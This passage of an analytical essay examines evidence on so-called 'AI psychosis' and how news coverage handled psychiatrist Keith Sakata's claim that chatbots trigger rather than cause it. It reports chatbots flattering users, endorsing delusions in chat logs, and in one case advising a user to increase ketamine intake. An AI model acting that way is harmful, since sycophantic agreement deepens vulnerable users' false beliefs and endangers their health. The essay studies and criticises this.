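Clinicians' own accounts sound more alarming. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that drew on accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them had no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist in California reported the same escalation in two of about 30 people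 she had evaluated on violent felony charges.

These accounts show that the problem extends well beyond Sakata's ward, but not how common it is, because clinicians who have seen such cases are more likely to talk to a reporter. The collections also overlap. One case in the Times, a healthcare worker on ADHD medication who thought her dead brother was communicating with her, is almost certainly Ms. A. The psychologist's seven patients may be among Vanderbilt's 28.

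In October 2025, OpenAI said that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. The Observer's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation into chatbot harms, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-related delusions. The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since some of so many users would be psychotic or manic in any given week anyway.

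The 0.013 percent that Bergson and colleagues write "converges" with OpenAI's figures isn't really comparable to them. It counts patients, over more than three years, whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, while OpenAI's figures count users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause.

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to reach people who never see a doctor by asking readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. The 4,156 people who answered reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each of them knew about 150 people well enough to notice such signs, which gives 77 cases among 623,400 people, or roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. He checked the method by using it to estimate how many people are identical twins or are named Michael, and got close to the true rates.

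Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to classify, and six of those did not seem psychotic. The other 60 divided as follows.

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, odd beliefs short of psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factors, now psychotic | 6 |

On these numbers, about 1 in 100,000 people a year develop psychosis after previously being well. That rate is uncertain because it is based on only six second-hand reports. The true number may be lower than six, because Alexander counted a person as free of risk factors if the reader hadn't mentioned any, and a reader could easily be unaware of a friend's bipolar diagnosis or drug habit. The survey supports Sakata's impression that most cases involve a vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot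 triggered any of them.

### Experiments on ordinary users

Trying to make healthy volunteers psychotic would be unethical, so experiments test milder effects. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default behavior made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth, which was much the same effect as giving people evidence that confirmed their guesses.

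The simulation by Chandra and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Besides the flattering chatbot, they tested one that made random false statements. It also led some simulated users to near certainty about a false claim, but the flattering chatbot did so more often at every level tested. Flattery did more harm because each answer followed the user's opinion and then strengthened it.

Real conversations show a similar loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed chat logs in which about 29 percent of the chatbots' messages and 15 percent of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. This counts against the idea that a chatbot merely reflects an illness already under way.

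*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) appears to describe the same logs, about 391,000 messages from 19 users, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The logs also cover only people whose conversations went wrong.

These studies make it plausible that a chatbot can give an ordinary person a false belief, but psychosis is more than a false belief. The people in the rule experiment were overconfident, and presumably most would have changed their minds if someone had told them the answer.

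### Vulnerability in hindsight

One objection to Sakata's claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people is that doctors look for vulnerability after the patient has fallen ill, and nearly always find some. Pierre and colleagues list factors that a careful history might reveal in people who seemed healthy, including undiagnosed mood disorders and a family history of psychosis, but also recent stress, caffeine, belief in the paranormal and "even just a willingness to suspend disbelief". Almost everyone has at least one of these. If any of them counts as a vulnerability, Sakata is right that "we're all vulnerable", but no patient could disprove his claim.

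The Observer describes Jim, a British sign-maker who had his first psychotic episode at 51 after weeks of long conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In hindsight, he had many risk factors. He had started smoking cannabis at 13, had been briefly addicted to heroin in his twenties, and had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder. He had also stopped sleeping. But his earlier troubles had not led to psychosis, and nobody would have predicted when he was 50 that he was about to have a first episode.

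Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, also had no history of mental illness when he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. But he must already have been taking ketamine, because Chandra and colleagues mention that he increased his intake on the chatbot's advice.

The usual reply is that risk comes in degrees, so caffeine and bipolar disorder shouldn't count equally. A 2026 survey, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, gives this some support. It compared 241 people at elevated risk of psychosis with 605 at low risk. About 18 percent of the elevated-risk group said they had discovered hidden or secret truths through AI, compared with under 4 percent of the low-risk group. Seventeen percent of the elevated-risk group and 3 percent of the low-risk group said AI had given them facts about how others were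 working to harm them.

This shows that vulnerability can be measured. But 22 of the 65 people who reported secret truths were in the low-risk group, so people at low risk can have these experiences too. Having one is still far from being psychotic, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether AI produced these ideas or people already had them.

The reply defends Sakata's view but also weakens it. If risk is a matter of degree, there is no sharp line between the vulnerable and the well. The claim that chatbots trigger psychosis only in vulnerable people then becomes the claim that they are more likely to trigger it in people at higher risk. The weaker claim is probably true, but it allows for an occasional patient like the Danish student, whose risk beforehand was about as low as anyone's.

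### Evidence that would decide it

To avoid the hindsight problem, a psychiatrist could read patients' records up to the day they began using a chatbot heavily and score their vulnerability without knowing who later became psychotic. If nearly all the patients who became psychotic had high scores, Sakata would be right about a claim that the scores could have disproved.

The joint study by UCSF and Stanford could help answer Sarma's question of which came first. Patients at UCSF's psychiatry clinics send in their chatbot logs, and the researchers compare them with the patients' mental health history and treatment records. If strange beliefs and 4 a.m. messages usually appear before the chatbot starts agreeing, the logs would support the view that heavy use is a symptom. They would support Østergaard's view if ordinary conversations turn strange only after weeks of praise from the chatbot.

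Showing that chatbot use came before the psychosis wouldn't prove that it was the cause, because something else, such as a new prescription or a run of bad nights, could have started the illness in the same week. The researchers would also need the comparison groups that Sakata's caseload lacked. Heavy users who don't become psychotic could include some of the depressed patients in the UCSF clinics, but these patients can't replace a group of healthy people, who don't attend a psychiatric clinic.

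For people at high risk, doctors could go further and run a trial. They could offer a randomly chosen half help with cutting down chatbot use, then count the psychotic episodes in both halves. Any such study would be impractical in people who were well, because it would find too few cases. If Alexander's strict estimate is roughly right, researchers who followed 100,000 healthy people for a year would expect to see one case.

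## How headlines handled the qualification

The first post in Sakata's twelve-post thread on X gives a very different impression from the seventh. He opened with twelve people who had lost touch with reality "because of AI", and promised to explain what AI psychosis looks like and "why it's spreading fast". He did not write until the seventh post that, as far as anyone knows, AI doesn't cause psychosis. The line about the trigger and the gun came in the eighth.

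Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued over this after someone posted a link to Sakata's thread, using its opening sentence as the title. One reader called the title "Click-Baity" and asked which of the two statements Sakata meant. Another accused him of "engagement farming". His defenders replied that nobody should judge a thread by its first post, any more than an article by its headline. A critic answered that this was no excuse when the link went to a single post. The site frontpage has a copy of the discussion.

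Two readers tried to reconcile the posts by taking them to mean that AI didn't make the patients psychotic but did make them ill enough to need a hospital. Sakata's sentence just about allows this, since "because of AI" could modify "hospitalized". But most people would connect it with the nearer phrase, "losing touch with reality", which makes AI the cause of the psychosis.

### Six articles compared

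Journalists also had to choose which part of Sakata's message to put first. Four of the six articles compared here covered his thread: Dupré's report for Futurism, Zafar's *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist After Seeing 12 Cases* (2025) on the technology site Wccftech, Anikó's *Artificial Intelligence Can Cause Psychosis!* on the gaming site The Geek, and NewsNation's *‘AI psychosis’ warnings grow as more depend on chatbots for support*. The other two are the Slow Boring interview and the Washington Post explainer that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran.

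| Article | Wording in the headline | Where the qualification appears |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Boring | "may not be causing psychosis" | In the headline |
| Zafar | "AI-Induced Psychosis" | Predisposition in the first sentence, other stressors in the last paragraph |
| Anikó | "Can Cause Psychosis!" | Predisposition in the first sentence, other stressors missing |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "What is ‘AI psychosis’" | Around the middle, from a psychotherapist instead of Sakata |
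| Dupré | "a Wave of AI Psychosis" | In the thirteenth of eighteen paragraphs |
| NewsNation | "‘AI psychosis’ warnings grow" | Nowhere |

Zafar and Anikó both mention predisposed people immediately, but neither reports Sakata's statement that AI doesn't cause psychosis. Dupré's qualification comes much later but is the fullest in the four reports on the thread, and includes the trigger-and-gun metaphor and the other stressors.

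Anikó lists Wccftech as a source and follows Zafar's article closely. The text is milder than Sakata's first post, since Anikó writes that the patients lost touch with reality "in connection with AI use" and not because of it. The headline, "Artificial Intelligence Can Cause Psychosis!", contradicts Sakata's view that AI does not cause psychosis. It is less wrong than it looks, because a trigger is a contributing cause, but a reader who sees only the headline cannot know that the claim concerns vulnerable people.

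NewsNation's report probably drew on Dupré's article, since much of the wording matches, but it leaves out the paragraph with the qualification. It also garbles Sakata's statement that chatbots "slip right into that vulnerability", meaning the brain's failure to update its beliefs. In NewsNation's version, ChatGPT and similar chatbots let a person "slip into vulnerability". This makes the vulnerability an effect of the chatbot, which is close to the opposite of what Sakata argued.

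Headlines can also be too reassuring. UCSF Magazine ran the headline "Can AI Cause Psychosis?" and answered "Probably not" in the line below. Karthik Sarma's answer in the interview covered only people with no risk factors.

### What a larger study found

Six hand-picked articles can show how the press treated the qualification, but not how often the press dropped it. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) is the nearest thing to a systematic count. It coded 71 articles, found through Google News, about 36 cases in which a specific person's mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot.

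They rated 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist, meaning that the wording stressed danger, catastrophe or an imminent threat. They rated 16 as neutral and put the rest in milder categories or under "moral panic". The articles' causal wording was more careful than the headlines might suggest. Of the 61 articles they coded for this, only five said that AI "caused" the harm, while 33 used "alleged". This caution may be more legal than medical, because lawsuits came up in 42 of the 45 articles with a coded entry for legal action, and newspapers use "alleged" when reporting any lawsuit.

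Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, such as an earlier illness or stress. Forty-eight quoted experts, so a lack of expert sources doesn't fully explain the omission. The experts may not have raised other explanations, or the reporters may have cut them. More than half the articles also did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, which readers would need to know first to apply Sakata's distinction.

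These figures don't measure the coverage of Sakata. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, after the first reports on his thread, and suicide was the most common outcome. Chung and colleagues also required each article to describe a specific case, which would exclude most stories about the thread, since Sakata didn't describe any individual patient in it.

### The Wall Street Journal's wording

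In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis Say Doctors* reported that Sakata had treated 12 hospitalized patients "with AI-induced psychosis", but also quoted him as saying that the technology "might not introduce the delusion". He said that the person tells the computer about a delusion, and the computer "accepts it as truth and reflects it back". He called the computer "complicit in cycling that delusion".

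The phrase "AI-induced" is outside the quotation marks, so it is the newspaper's description and not necessarily Sakata's. Doctors who diagnose substance-induced psychosis mean that a drug caused it, and a reader would naturally assume the same about AI. Sakata had called what he saw "A.I.-aided psychosis" in the Slow Boring interview, and in the thread he had denied that there was any "AI-induced schizophrenia".

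Two other sites then retold the report, one under a weaker headline and the other under a stronger one. Slashdot's was the weaker, *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. It fits the article better than the original headline, because the Journal reports only that top psychiatrists increasingly agree that chatbots "might be linked" to psychosis.

By contrast, Futurism's headline for Landymore's article was *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis*. "Almost certainly" is much stronger than "might be", and "developing" suggests that people became psychotic through using AI. Sakata's remark that the technology might not introduce the delusion appears in the fourth paragraph, right after a sentence describing his patients as "hospitalized because of AI-induced psychosis". Landymore reports that psychiatrists are wary of saying that chatbots outright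 cause psychosis, but only in the second-to-last paragraph.

The article also says that about half a million ChatGPT users a week are "showing signs of AI psychosis". OpenAI had estimated how many users may be ill, whatever the cause. Adding "AI" turned that estimate into a count of people with an illness linked to AI. This is a more serious error than a sensational headline, because the rest of the article doesn't correct it.

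### Who dropped the qualification

There is a good case that the press mishandled Sakata's qualification. He stated it plainly on the first day, and a reporter could have read all twelve posts in a few minutes. He also kept repeating it. He told Mashable, in an article that CCStartup excerpts: "I don't think AI causes psychosis, but I do think it can supercharge vulnerabilities."

Lack of space is a weak excuse for omitting the qualification. Slow Boring fitted it into a headline, and *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025) had used the more careful verb in TIME six days before the thread. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry, which is only a few paragraphs long, quotes "because of AI" and then adds that AI may not cause psychosis.

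The headlines about Sakata's view were also part of a wider pattern. In *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast*, Michael Halassa praises the investigative reporting on these cases but objects to headlines in which chatbots "cause" psychosis, "manipulate" users or "prey" on vulnerable minds. These verbs imply that the software has intentions as well as effects, whereas Sakata describes a program that predicts agreeable words, which requires no intentions.

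The case against Sakata is that the most alarming headlines often followed his first post. He wrote "because of AI" himself, and that is a causal claim. Futurism's "wave" is a fair paraphrase of his "spreading fast", which he couldn't have known from one caseload. People on X often see a single post without the rest of the thread, so he should have expected the claim in his first post to reach more people than the correction in his seventh. He could have avoided most of this by writing "I've seen 12 vulnerable people hospitalized after AI made their psychosis worse", which is hardly longer.

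Sakata and the press seem to share the blame for the August coverage fairly evenly. Sakata supplied the causal wording, and some of the sites that repeated it left out a correction that was available to them. NewsNation has the weakest defense, because it omitted the qualification altogether. The press bears more of the responsibility for the December coverage, because Sakata had by then said several times that AI wasn't the cause, and the Journal printed "AI-induced" in the same article as a quotation that suggests otherwise.

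### The dispute over the label

Even careful articles about Sakata usually had "AI psychosis" in the headline, and some psychiatrists think the phrase is misleading by itself. Sakata used it with reservations, telling Business Insider that it was "not a clinical term" and that "we really just don't have the words for what we're seeing", according to *San Francisco psychiatrist warns of rise in AI psychosis cases*. He didn't invent it, since Hart was already explaining it to TIME's readers on August 5. But when a hospital psychiatrist uses a social media phrase, it sounds more medical, even if he says it isn't a clinical term. Dazed, a culture magazine, credited him with the term and described it as an "AI-induced" break.

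Sarma dislikes the label because it implies that AI causes the psychosis directly, "which may not be true". He and his colleague Joseph Pierre prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which also covers a patient who used a chatbot heavily because they were already ill. But this term is so broad that it fits both a patient whose chatbot encouraged a delusion for months and one who only mentioned ChatGPT on admission.

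James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, objects instead to the word "psychosis". WIRED quoted him in a September 2025 article headlined "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All", which O'Toole (2025) excerpted for the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. MacCabe argues that the case reports are almost entirely about delusions, and that there is no evidence that AI affects hallucinations or other features of psychosis. Psychiatrists diagnose patients who have only delusions with delusional disorder, so he suggested the term "AI delusional disorder".

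This describes the symptoms more precisely but doesn't answer Sarma's objection, because putting "AI" first still suggests that AI is the cause. "Disorder" also sounds more like an official diagnosis than "AI psychosis" does, and it may be the wrong diagnosis for many of the patients. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that many of the cases in the news look like acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly and clear up within weeks or even days. Delusional disorder usually lasts much longer. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since nobody outside the clinics knows most of these patients' diagnoses.

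Researchers who want to avoid naming a diagnosis can name the symptom. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses "AI delusions" for this reason, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) mentions "AI-associated delusions" as another option. The second phrase addresses both Sarma's and MacCabe's concerns, but it would be a poor fit for the manic or disorganized patients Sakata and others have described.

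Nielsen and Osler mainly object that the label groups patients by what their delusions are about. A belief that the neighbors are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment, and nobody would call all three "neighbor psychosis". The label also suggests a new illness, and the Inquirer's summary line refers to "what appears to be a new condition". But delusions about machines date back to at least 1810, when one of the earliest detailed accounts of schizophrenia described a man who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

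They also worry that people with an intense but harmless attachment to a chatbot will keep quiet about it for fear of being called psychotic. That would make it harder for families and doctors to notice the few who are becoming ill, and would undermine Sakata's advice to ask patients about AI use.

Even so, Nielsen and Osler see a reason to keep the phrase. It attracts public attention, which is one of the few ways to put pressure on AI companies without strong regulation. They think public anger probably helped push OpenAI to make GPT-5 less agreeable, although the company made it friendlier again within weeks when users complained. One could defend Sakata's first post the same way, since it reached far more people than a careful case series would have. But this kind of pressure doesn't require exaggeration, because a company should fix a chatbot that makes psychosis worse even if the chatbot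 never starts it.

The loose label is harder to defend in research. John Torous complains in the Harvard interview that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis", which makes it harder to identify the people whose illness AI may have induced. One definition that Nielsen and Osler criticize covers any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after heavy chatbot use, so it would include a person with an anxiety disorder who merely worries more. The Vanderbilt team put "Artificial Intelligence Psychosis" in its study's title but counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report very different rates of "AI psychosis" in the same hospital, even if both were done correctly.
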